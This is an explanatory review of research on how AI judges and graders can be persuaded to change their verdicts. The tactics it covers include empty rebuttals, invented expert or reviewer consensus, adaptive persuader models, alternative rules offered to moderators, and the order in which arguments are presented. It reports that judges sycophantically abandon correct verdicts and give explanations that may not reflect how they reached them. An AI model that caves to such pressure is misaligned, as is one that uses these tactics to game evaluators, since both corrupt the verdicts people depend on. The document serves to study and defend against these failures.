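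Explanations can also push the threshold the other way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against explicit requirements, such as a low price and good service. Whenever a recommendation broke a requirement, the models could see a customer review that revealed the problem. The recommendations came either with no explanation of how the assistant had reached them or with explanations of increasing detail. In the most detailed explanations, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement that a bad recommendation broke.

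The judges caught at least 99% of bad recommendations at every level of detail. But they wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations without an account and 60% with the most detailed account. The paper counts a rejection as the "yes" answer, which reverses the sign of c. In JUPE's terms, the acceptance threshold rose from 0.94 to 1.58, and d' rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Most of the shift came from three open models, and two Claude Opus models barely changed.

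It isn't clear why the two studies found opposite results. The instructions in the restaurant study told judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, so each extra claim may have given them another thing to doubt. The judges also often couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. They gave this reason for about 60% of their wrongful rejections and stopped giving it when Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews, although detailed accounts still made the open models stricter.

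Thresholds generally seem easy to move. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes designed to bias language models towards one answer reliably shifted the threshold in all 14 comparisons, but reliably shifted d' in only three. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern across 13 models when it varied their standing instructions. A judge's threshold therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and an author's message is part of what the judge reads.

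### Why a lower threshold is not proof of a new reading

The judges in JUPE had no ambiguous criterion to reinterpret. The prompt asked only whether the answer was correct given the image, and the researchers had removed questions that a screening model flagged as ambiguous. Something changed in those judges, but it was probably not their understanding of the word "correct", so JUPE does not show that an advocate can talk a judge into a lenient reading.

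A change in a judge's reading could also be mistaken for a lower threshold, because both could produce the same figures. Suppose a judge grades 100 reports that have a source for every main claim and 100 that do not. Judged by the strict reading, it correctly rejects 80 of the second group and wrongly rejects 20 of the first, because it sometimes overlooks a source. This gives d' = 1.68 and c = 0.

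Now an author persuades the judge to adopt the lenient reading. Of the 100 reports with gaps, 50 lack sources only for undisputed claims, and the judge now rejects 5 of these. It still rejects 40 of the other 50, which leave a contested claim without a source. It rejects only 5 of the fully sourced reports, because overlooking the source for an undisputed claim no longer leads it to reject a report. The rejection rates are now 45% and 5%, so d' is 1.52 and c is −0.89. On these figures alone, the judge seems merely to have become more lenient across the board.

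Psychologists know this problem from experiments on perception. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) describes a person in a dark room who presses a button on seeing a faint light. When the experimenter introduces a large fine for each missed light, the person presses more often, whether or not there is a light. The measured bias changes, but d', the measure of sensitivity, does not. The results would be the same whether the person saw the same lights and just pressed more readily, as most people would say, or everything had started to look slightly brighter. Witt, Taylor and colleagues make this point about the method as a whole in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*.

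Adding 0.4 to the judge's impression of every answer, with the threshold fixed, produces the same rejection rates as lowering the threshold by 0.4, so no one can tell from the two rates which change was made.

In the invented case, though, the verdicts on individual reports suggest that the judge did not lower its threshold. It still rejected 40 of the 50 reports that left a contested claim without a source, and many of those would also have passed if the threshold had fallen. To detect a new reading, researchers therefore need some submissions that would get different verdicts under the old and new readings and some that would get the same verdict.

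### An experiment that could tell them apart

One design tests two kinds of argument on both a clear criterion and an ambiguous one. The clear criterion might be "every main claim cites a source", and the ambiguous one is our "adequate evidence". One message makes a factual argument by identifying where in the report the sources are. The other makes an argument about meaning, which is that only contested claims need sources. Both messages should be true, equally long and equally polite. Each judge also grades every report without seeing a message, so researchers can count how many verdicts change.

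For reports that lack sources only for undisputed claims, a judge that responded only to relevant arguments would behave like this:

| | Argument about facts | Argument about meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear criterion | Corrects oversights, otherwise no change | No change, as the wording leaves no room |
| Ambiguous criterion | Corrects oversights, otherwise no change | More passes, if the judge finds the lenient reading convincing |

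Real judges will probably pass more reports in every cell, because any supportive text may lower the threshold. The relevant measure is how much more ambiguity increases the effect of the argument about meaning than the effect of the argument about facts. Suppose the argument about facts raises the pass rate by 10 points under the clear criterion and 13 under the ambiguous one, while the argument about meaning raises it by 12 and 35. The difference is (35 − 12) − (13 − 10), or 20 points. A lower threshold alone would not easily explain those 20 points, since it should also have increased the effect of the argument about facts.

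A large change in the upper right cell would be worrying for a different reason. It would mean the judge had set aside plain wording because somebody asked it to.

The expectation for the clear row matches how *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats legal questions. If a question has one right answer, a competent decision-maker should find it whatever the parties argue. Hard questions have no agreed answer to check against. This is also why the experiment counts changed verdicts. On reports where the two readings give different verdicts, d' and c would depend on which reading the researchers had used to label the reports.

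Two controls would make the result more convincing. The first is to include reports that leave a contested claim without a source. These fail under either reading of the criterion, so an argument for the lenient reading should not help them. The second is to include messages that argue for the strict reading. If these also produced more passes, the judge would be reacting to the presence of a supportive-sounding message rather than to its argument about the criterion.

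### When the criterion does not control the verdict

The experiment assumes that the judge applies the criterion. Uyar calls this property criterion fidelity in *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*. A verdict should change when the meaning of the criterion changes, and stay the same when only the wording does. In one test, two small open models compared pairs of short biographies. Both biographies were true, and a weighted rubric determined which fact counted for more. Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly on 78% of the original rubrics, but for only 50% of the pairs was it correct under all four versions of the rubric (the original, two paraphrases and one with the weights reversed). The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 73% and 22%.

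Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran an even simpler check in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* and got worse results. When they reversed what a medical criterion required, the judge changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for answers from one model and 32% for another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so errors in the test may account for part of these low rates.

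A judge's prior beliefs can stop it from applying a criterion. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told judges to mark answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. An answer that matched the false reference should have passed, but many judges failed it because it contradicted their prior beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by as much as 49 points. When the replacement matched the judge's beliefs, the problem almost disappeared. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points, which suggests that newer judges are much better at applying a standard that conflicts with their beliefs.

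A model's beliefs also affect how it judges quality. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive a text was on a scale from 1 to 7. One model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and the same sentence with "cannot" a 6. Neither contains an argument, and human raters gave both a 1. Telling the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with the claim did not remove the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. In 88% of the failures analysed, the model wrote that the text lacked evidence but still gave it a high score.

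Zahraei and colleagues tested a possible defense of the models, that true claims really are more persuasive. They trained a model on invented documents praising a fictional man, so there were no facts about him to learn. Its rating for the bare claim that he was honest rose from 1 to 6.

The evidence does not show that judges generally put their beliefs before the criterion. Uyar rejects that conclusion for the biographies, where both options were true and many of the errors came from the order in which the model saw them. The numbers attached to a rubric's levels can also affect scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed those numbers while keeping the levels' descriptions, and found no judge whose scores were completely unaffected.

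A judge might therefore pass the two unsourced claims in our report simply because its background knowledge confirms them. Researchers could then attribute the verdict to the author's argument about "adequate" when the argument had little effect. Before testing any argument, they should replace the criterion with an explicitly strict version, then an explicitly lenient one, and see whether the verdicts differ. If they don't, an argument about the meaning of "adequate" cannot be changing the verdict by changing how the judge interprets the criterion.

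## How often one-sided argument changes an AI judge's verdict

An early experiment on persuading AI judges used mathematics, where persuasion should not affect the score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to score wrong solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5. GPT-4o had written the solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation, and people had checked them. The researchers then added a short appeal to each solution without changing the mathematics. Some appeals flattered the judge, asked for pity or stressed the effort behind the work. Others cited an expert or a majority who approved of the solution, or suggested that a high score would fit the judge's earlier verdicts or its role as a fair evaluator.

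A wrong solution is wrong under any reading of "correct", and none of the seven appeals proposed a reading. An expert's approval would be some evidence if it were real, but the judge has the whole solution and can check the working. The experiment therefore tests the effect of rhetoric and, like JUPE, leaves open whether an author could persuade a judge to adopt a new reading.

The appeals generally raised the judges' scores slightly. The largest average increase was 8%, when the average score GPT-3.5 gave on a set of competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 after an appeal to its earlier verdicts. For the four judges reported in most detail, stressing effort raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, while asking for pity raised it in only 7. Hwang and colleagues also give an average increase for each kind of appeal, but these averages leave out every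 case in which the score did not rise. This omission matters most for GPT-4o, which gave lower scores in 28 of its 42 combinations of appeal and problem set. Telling it that most people agreed with a solution lowered its scores on all six sets.

Two appeals together worked better than one, raising Qwen2.5-14B's scores by up to 10.6%. Telling this judge to ignore persuasion only partly helped. The judges' ordinary leniency was a larger problem than the appeals. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions an average of about 4 out of 5 without any appeal. Some credit for mostly sound working is reasonable, but a score that high leaves little room for an appeal to raise it.

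### Frontier judges under sustained pressure

Researchers at Meta put nine newer judges under much heavier pressure in *Jagged Judges* (2026). The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They judged whether chatbot replies were safe (on three datasets), whether a text was toxic, whether an AI system had written it, whether answers to political questions hedged, and whether those answers refused the request. Each of these seven tasks had a yes-or-no version and a five-point version, for 14 in all.

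The judge first gave a verdict without any pressure. A challenger then argued for the opposite verdict for up to ten rounds. The mildest challenge only expressed doubt and asked the judge to reconsider. The second gave a counterargument, and the third attributed the counterargument to an experienced expert. The fourth, the strongest scripted challenge, claimed that three independent reviewers had reached the opposite verdict and gave an argument from each. The expert and reviewers were invented, and language models had written the arguments in advance. The fifth kind of challenge mixed these tactics. In the sixth, another model read the conversation so far and wrote each message to attack the judge's latest reasoning.

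On a yes-or-no task, any change from the first verdict is a flip. On the five-point scale, the verdict has to move by at least two points, so a move from 4 to 2 counts and a move from 4 to 3 does not. These are the average shares of verdicts that differed from the original after one round and after ten:

| Pressure | Yes-or-no, round 1 | Yes-or-no, round 10 | Five-point, round 1 | Five-point, round 10 |
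|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Fabricated consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixed tactics | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

On the yes-or-no tasks, ten requests to reconsider flipped slightly more verdicts than ten repetitions of a counterargument, although the requests gave no reason to change the verdict. Attributing the argument to an expert added only about two points. Much of the change on these tasks therefore seems to come from the challenge itself, and less from its content.

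The five-point scale looks steadier partly because a one-point move doesn't count as a flip, even though it could turn an author's pass into a fail if the pass mark lies between the two scores. The gap between the five-point and yes-or-no scales also narrows over ten rounds, because many yes-or-no verdicts flip at the first challenge, while five-point verdicts tend to shift gradually.

*Jagged Judges* reports headline flip rates of 25–71% under scripted pressure and 62–91% with the adaptive persuader, higher than most of the rates in the table. Both ranges run from the steadiest task to the least steady, averaged over the nine judges. The first range matches the results for fabricated consensus on yes-or-no tasks. With a plain counterargument on a five-point scale, the rate for one safety dataset was only 2.2%. The second range counts an item as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded.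 A single persuader flipped between 36% and 62% of the verdicts of judges from other companies, depending on the persuader model.

Noise accounts for only a small part of this. The judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts, depending on the model, when the researchers repeated a request, added random characters that the judge was told to ignore, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. But the judges differed greatly in how many more verdicts they changed in response to an argument. After one scripted challenge, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped 7% of its verdicts, barely more than its noise rate of about 6%, while GPT-5 flipped 32%. A judge's noise rate is also a poor guide to how easily it can be persuaded. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest noise rate, at 2%, but was the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure.

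The researchers chose borderline items for most tasks, which raises the flip rates. To see by how much, they repeated one yes-or-no safety task with an unfiltered sample of 100 items. Scripted pressure flipped 12–20% of verdicts in this sample, compared with 18–29% on the borderline items. The adaptive persuader's rate hardly changed, at 70.3% in the unfiltered sample and 69.7% on the borderline items. If other tasks behave the same way, clear-cut cases give a judge some protection against scripted pressure but very little against an adaptive persuader. As the researchers note, most AI judges give one verdict and never receive a reply, so this danger mainly concerns systems that let people argue back.

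### Criteria without an agreed right answer

Nobody has established the correct verdicts for the hedging and refusal tasks. On the yes-or-no versions of these tasks, fabricated consensus flipped 54% of verdicts about hedging and 69% about refusal, compared with 25–44% for safety and toxicity. The hedging rubric has much the same difficulty as "adequate evidence", because a judge must decide how many caveats make an answer "hedged" and how serious they must be.

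The most effective kind of pressure also differed between tasks. On the yes-or-no versions of all four safety and toxicity tasks, mild doubt flipped more verdicts than a counterargument did. On the yes-or-no version of the hedging task, mild doubt flipped 12% of verdicts, a counterargument 30%, and the same kind of argument from a claimed expert 39%. We would expect this if arguments about the meaning of "hedging" were having an effect, but on the five-point version mild doubt and a counterargument worked about equally well.

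Ambiguity may cause high flip rates, but so may a judge's inability to check a claim, even if everyone agrees on what the claim means. Under fabricated consensus, detecting AI-written text had the highest flip rate of any yes-or-no task, at 71%. That task has a right answer, since either a person or a machine wrote the text, but the judge can't look up who wrote it and has to guess from the style.

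Some more direct evidence that ambiguity matters comes from one of the safety datasets, in which three people had labelled each item. Fabricated consensus flipped 37% of the yes-or-no verdicts on items they disagreed about and 27% on items they agreed about. Disagreement among the AI judges predicted flips even better. However, people may disagree about an item because it is hard to understand rather than because the rule has two readings.

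The hedging results also changed direction with the scale. Under fabricated consensus, 90% of the yes-or-no flips were towards "hedged", while on the five-point scale about two thirds were towards less hedging. Perhaps a challenger can use a single caveat to argue either that an answer is hedged or that it deserves a low hedging score. Alternatively, the judges may have first called most answers "not hedged", in which case most flips had to be towards "hedged", because a yes-or-no verdict can only flip to the other answer. The data don't show which explanation is right, because *Jagged Judges* recorded the judges' verdicts but not how they interpreted the criterion.

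### Corrections, corruptions and deference

A flip can improve a verdict. On the datasets with known right answers, *Jagged Judges* calls a flip corrective if it moves towards the correct label and corrupting if it moves away. Depending on the kind of scripted pressure, between 56% and 63% of flips were corrupting. With the adaptive persuader, 70% were. Flips were significantly more often corrective than corrupting in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure.

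These shares are easy to misread because they depend on how often the judge was right to begin with. Suppose a judge is right about 75 items out of 100, and under pressure it reverses 20 of its right verdicts and 12 of its 25 wrong ones. Then 20 of the 32 flips, or 62.5%, are corrupting, and its accuracy falls from 75% to 67%. Yet the judge reversed only 27% of its right verdicts, compared with 48% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell because it had more right verdicts to lose, even though it was less likely to reverse each one.

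Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found this difference when they tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. They chose questions so that each model's first answer was right about half the time, then showed it another model's reasoning for a different answer. Whenever the first answer was wrong, the other model's was right. The models accepted the other answer in 66% of the cases where they had been wrong and in 45% of those where they had been right, so more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

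In an appeals system, the same judge could therefore do good or harm depending on who appeals. Listening to authors may improve the grades overall if the first round of grading was careless and many of them have a real grievance, but it will mostly produce undeserved passes if most of those who appeal deserved to fail.

Researchers often explain such changes by sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. Earlier work cited in *Jagged Judges* traces this tendency to training on human preferences, which can reinforce giving in. Kim and Khashabi tested this explanation by presenting the same reasoning in two ways. In one, a user challenged the model's answer with it. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the one it judged more accurate. On average, the models accepted the challenger's answer 56% of the time when a user objected and 44%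 of the time when they compared the answers side by side. GPT-4o mini was the only model that accepted it more often in the side-by-side comparison.

Deference to a user therefore explains only part of the effect. The models abandoned an average of 45% of their right answers when a user objected, and still abandoned 31% when the answers were presented side by side. Some of that 31% must come from failure to recognise the better argument.

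The wording of an objection made an even larger difference. The models adopted a different answer 84.5% of the time when a user stated it casually, with complete confidence and no reasons, but 24% of the time when a more formal message asked them to assess the same answer, also without reasons. The confident message may have worked partly because it sounded like an instruction, in which case the models were obeying the user more than being persuaded.

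When the tone stayed formal, adding half of the challenger's reasoning raised acceptance from 24% to 43%, and adding all of it raised acceptance to 56%. An independent model also scored the arguments in 319 of these exchanges. On average, the challenger's reasoning was slightly better than the original when the challenged model accepted the challenge, and clearly worse when it did not. So the models could tell good reasoning from bad to some extent, and that ability would be worth keeping in a judge that hears appeals.

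### Appeals from authors and students

In academic peer review, authors routinely reply to the reviewer who scored their paper. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested how AI reviewers respond to a reply with no substance. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025, with equal numbers from each of four decision categories, from rejected papers to those chosen for talks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 scored each paper out of 10 and then received a confident rebuttal that disputed their criticisms without any new evidence. The average score rose by 0.65 with GPT-5.1 and 0.42 with Gemini 2.5. Over 80% of papers gained, and none lost. (The article gives the exact share as 81% in one place and 89% in another.)

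Rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones, so the rebuttals did not simply raise the scores of papers that the reviewers had undervalued. But the experiment has no condition in which the AI reviewer rescores the paper without a rebuttal, or in which the authors supply real evidence, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the authors' confidence or whether a sound reply would have raised scores more than an empty one.

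Human reviewers seem harder than AI judges to sway with empty replies. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) analysed reviews from the 2024 and 2025 conferences and found that precise, evidence-backed clarifications were most strongly associated with higher scores, while vague or defensive replies had little effect. Rebuttals mainly affected borderline papers. Social pressure also affected human reviewers, as the scores of fellow reviewers were among the best predictors of whether a reviewer would change their own. This may be a milder version of what fabricated consensus does to an AI judge. The comparison is only partial, because the human study observed real replies, and authors with strong papers can probably write better ones. *Jagged Judges* has no human baseline.

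Real rebuttals may also make AI reviewers worse. *ReviewerToo* (2025) tested AI reviewers on ICLR papers and found that their performance consistently dropped after rebuttal rounds. It suggests sycophancy as a possible cause.

Students have also appealed to an AI grader with real marks at stake. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, used language models to mark about 850 papers in a programming course at a Turkish university. Students made 185 appeals. For each one, a model received the question, the rubric, the student's answer, the original marking and the student's objection, and decided whether to change the grade. It changed the grade in 137 cases, or 74%. The average grade of the appealed papers rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100.

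That could mean that the model gave in too easily or that the original marking was poor. Students complained of getting no marks for partly correct answers and of losing marks over minor slips, such as mixing up the syntax of two programming languages. Some of these complaints were about how to read the rubric, which offered partial marks for incomplete explanations without defining exactly how incomplete an explanation could be. The starting average of 21.6 also left far more room for grades to rise than to fall. Aytutuldu and colleagues did not have human markers check the new grades, and did not re-mark the same papers without the students' objections, so the study does not show whether the increases were justified.

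### Proposing a different rule to a moderator

The experiment closest to lobbying a judge to reinterpret its criteria concerns hate speech. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to label social media posts as hateful or normal, then told them that a trained human annotator had reached the opposite verdict. In the first of four versions, the annotator simply disagreed. In the second, the annotator gave a reason specific to the post, such as that it was a joke. In the third, the annotator had used a different rule for where hate speech begins. The fourth combined the rule and the reason.

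Comparing the first and third versions shows what a new rule adds to mere disagreement. The table gives the percentage of posts that each model labelled correctly on one of the two datasets, when every rebuttal argued for the wrong label:

| Judge | No rebuttal | Disagreement only | Reason about the post | New rule | Rule and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84 | 81 | 71 | 72 | 63 |
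| Gemini 2.5 | 85 | 65 | 61 | 44 | 52 |
| Claude 4.5 | 86 | 42 | 49 | 38 | 38 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78 | 74 | 47 | 67 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 52 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 lost 20 points when the annotator merely disagreed and another 21 when the annotator cited a new rule. Claude 4.5 lost 44 points to disagreement alone, and the rule made little further difference. A researcher who had tested only the new rule would have found both models very open to reinterpreting the criteria, although Claude 4.5 changed its verdict almost as often without the rule.

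The result for GPT-5.1 is more worrying given what the two rules said, because the model set aside fairly plain wording in its instructions when an annotator reported using another rule. The instructions said that a text could be hateful either explicitly or implicitly. The annotator argued for approving hateful posts by citing a narrow rule that covered only open and deliberate attacks, which contradicts those instructions. For condemning harmless posts, the annotator cited a broad rule that included implicit hostility, which largely agrees with them. GPT-5.1 should have found the broad rule easier to accept, but that rule lowered its accuracy on harmless posts by only 2 points more than disagreement alone, while the narrow rule lowered its accuracy on hateful posts by 15 points more.

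The annotator never explained why the other rule was the right reading of the instructions, so this is not quite an argument about meaning. A judge might reasonably treat a trained annotator as a reliable source on the current policy. If so, it was following an instruction from an apparent authority, and the same rule might have been less effective coming from an author with an obvious interest in the verdict.

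Lu and colleagues also tested two of the smaller models with rebuttals that argued for the correct label. Averaged over both datasets and all four versions, misleading rebuttals lowered accuracy by about 26 points and correct ones raised it by about 15. These models were initially right about 73% of the time, so misleading rebuttals overturned roughly 36% of their right verdicts, and correct rebuttals overturned roughly 54% of their wrong ones. As with the multiple-choice questions, wrong verdicts were easier to change, but there were fewer of them.

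Most of the models, with the clear exception of Llama-3.1-8B, were easier to persuade that a harmless post was hateful than that a hateful one was harmless. If one of these models were the judge, people who report posts would have an easier time than people who want their own posts restored, even if both sides argued equally well.

The researchers also had one model, Qwen3-8B, explain its final verdicts. When the annotator had cited a new rule, the explanations more often pointed to evidence in the post that fitted the final verdict than acknowledged that the annotator had changed it. On one dataset, 34% did the first and 8% did the second. When the annotator gave both a rule and a reason, up to 60.5% of the explanations acknowledged a change. The researchers had no category for explanations that described a changed understanding of the rule. The model also wrote the explanations after giving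 its verdicts, with the annotator's message still in view, so they may justify verdicts it had reached in some other way.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited how AI moderators handle slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Explicit definitions in the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A judge that repeats an author's definition of "adequate" in its explanation may therefore have reached its verdict without using that definition. The verdict alone is no better evidence of how a judge read the criterion, because the judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually kept its verdict even when they reversed the criterion.

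A few studies record how an AI grader interprets a rubric, but only when nobody argues with it. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model agreed with graduate teaching assistants on the quality of 67% of solutions, while the graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87%. The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did, because the rubric let the grader decide whether an error was "major" or "minor". Similarly, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* compared how human examiners and AI judges treated a missing section number in the Thai bar examination.

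## What happens when both sides argue before the judge

The judges that gave way to authors, annotators and invented reviewers had mostly heard only one side. In the dispute over our report, a rival who wants it to fail could reply that outsiders can't check an unsourced claim, even if specialists know it well. Courts rely on such replies, and hearing both sides is the obvious remedy for one-sided lobbying.

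### Why a judge should listen, and how far

Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar, and David Lillis, a computer scientist, give two reasons in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* for letting parties argue. One is fairness, because people subject to a decision have a right to put their case, which lawyers express in the maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". The other is accuracy, since a party may raise a point the judge missed. Both reasons assume that an argument can affect the decision, because a judge who has already decided can't give a fair hearing or learn anything from the arguments.

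The verdict should not depend on who argues better. If two authors submit equally well-sourced reports and only the one with the better advocate passes, the criterion has not decided the result. Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026) warns that AI judges could favour parties with better lawyers or more sophisticated AI tools.

A judge is duly persuadable if its verdict changes when an argument supplies a good reason it had missed or underrated, and unduly persuadable if its verdict changes with the advocate's fluency, confidence or speaking order while the reasons stay the same. For example, the author may give as a reason that the word "adequate" must soften the demand somehow. A judge that accepts this reason in a polished letter but rejects it in a clumsy one is unduly persuadable. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because clear writing helps a judge understand a reason, so good advocates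 will always have some advantage.

### Fifteen cases that divided the courts

Suttle and Lillis wanted questions whose answers could properly depend on argument, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from the US Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each party, each from a different advocate. It had to decide as a court in the case's country would. The researchers ran 24,000 trials with 20 judge configurations, which included large and small models and different reasoning settings for the same model.

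The software assigned advocates to sides at random, so over many trials the merits of the cases should cancel out. If a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. Pairwise persuadability measures how far the results depart from that:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 to p₂ gives the stronger advocate's win rate. p₂ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the judge always sides with the same advocate. Population persuadability is the sum of the differences in wins across all six pairs of advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials.

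Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of trials on average. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% to over 90%. Every judge was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. But the formula counts any difference in wins as persuasion, including differences due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that chose at random would score about 0.04 on average, half the lowest population score in the study.

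A score of 0 isn't the ideal either, because the score rises equally whether a stronger advocate wins by finding a better point, which is due persuasion, or by presenting the same point more attractively, which is undue.

### Independent judges and confused ones

A low score also has two possible causes. A judge may form its own view of a case and keep to it, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one, so both advocates win about equally often. The second cause may explain the result for GPT-5 nano, a small model that had the lowest population score with reasoning at the minimum setting.

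To separate the two causes, Suttle and Lillis ran one-sided trials on the same cases. Each judge first decided a case without any argument, then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. In one version, the judge saw the facts and the argument but not its earlier verdict. In the other, the earlier verdict was still in the conversation, and the argument came as the user's reply. An independent judge should usually keep its verdict, while a judge that can't assess arguments will probably accept the only one it receives.

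These are the results for seven of the 20 configurations, along with the effect of reversing the order of two opposing arguments:

| Judge | Population persuadability | Changed verdict: argument alone | Changed verdict: own earlier verdict shown | Winner changed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | 0.110 | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 11% | 17% |
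| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.125 | 29% | 88% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.185 | 76% | 59% | 16% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 86% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 82% | 77% | 58% |

(Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so the last three columns are for its successor. Both Gemini models used the higher reasoning setting.)

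Gemini and Magistral have nearly the same population score, but a single argument changed 7% of Gemini's verdicts and 86% of Magistral's. The low score therefore probably reflects independence in Gemini and an inability to compare arguments in Magistral. GPT-5 nano's results resemble Magistral's. DeepSeek-chat was easy to sway in both settings, yet reversing the order of the arguments seldom changed its verdict. It seems able to identify the argument it rates stronger in either position, but to exercise little independent judgment.

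Unlike the other models, all four Claude configurations changed their verdicts more often, by 31 to 59 percentage points, when they could see that they had already decided the other way. GPT-5.1 seems to have been anchored by its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, since the argument is presented as a user's objection. Having two opposing advocates largely removes that pressure because there is no single user to please. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparisons also suggest this.

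### The order of the arguments

The researchers repeated every trial between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Three judges consistently favoured the party presented first, and five favoured the party presented second. The others had no consistent preference for either position.

Some of these changes are noise. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided cases without arguments, it gave its most common verdict 92% of the time. Two runs on identical input could therefore differ up to 15% of the time, so noise alone could explain the 11% in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time, so two runs should differ in at most 6% of cases. Unless arguments make it much noisier, order accounts for most of its 18%. Any effect of order is undue, because a party's place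 in the prompt is no reason for it to win.

It is hard to predict whether speaking first or second will help a debater. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models debate moral dilemmas and other contested questions in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of six pairings. This may partly reflect a real advantage, because the second speaker can answer the other's latest point and has the last word. But *When Order Matters* (2026) found that the first speaker had more influence when agents discussed a question in turn and settled it by majority. Anyone using an AI judge can run each case in both orders to see which verdicts change, although this doubles the cost.

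### Better points or better prose

Suttle and Lillis tested in several ways whether advocates won through legal content or rhetorical form. For half of the arguments, they gave the advocates a summary of what lawyers had argued in the real case. If strong advocates win by finding points that weak ones miss, giving both the same points should narrow the gap. Population persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the drop was never statistically significant.

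They also had an advocate argue against itself, with the summary given to only one side. They tested two advocates before four judges, and the side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations, taking 51% to 68% of trials. The benefit was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate. Better points therefore help a little. But a strong advocate may think of the best points without a summary, so this result doesn't prove that style explains the rest of an advocate's success.

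In another test, judges were less persuadable in Irish cases than in American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know more American law, so the researchers take this as a hint that legal substance plays a part. But with only five cases from each country, the difference could easily come from the particular cases.

Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of a case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. Like the AI judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. But neither put GPT-4o last, as the AI judges consistently did, so the AI judges seem to respond to something the graduates did not value. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, and guessing would have produced about 90 agreements. The study did not test how persuadable experienced judges are, so it does not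 show whether a good barrister would have a smaller advantage before a human judge than before an AI judge.

Arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law also won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This is surprising because He and colleagues found that models tend to read rules by their purpose. But Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, in which case the weakness is in their position rather than the type of argument. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made purpose its main argument in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three.

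### The claim that debate favours the truth

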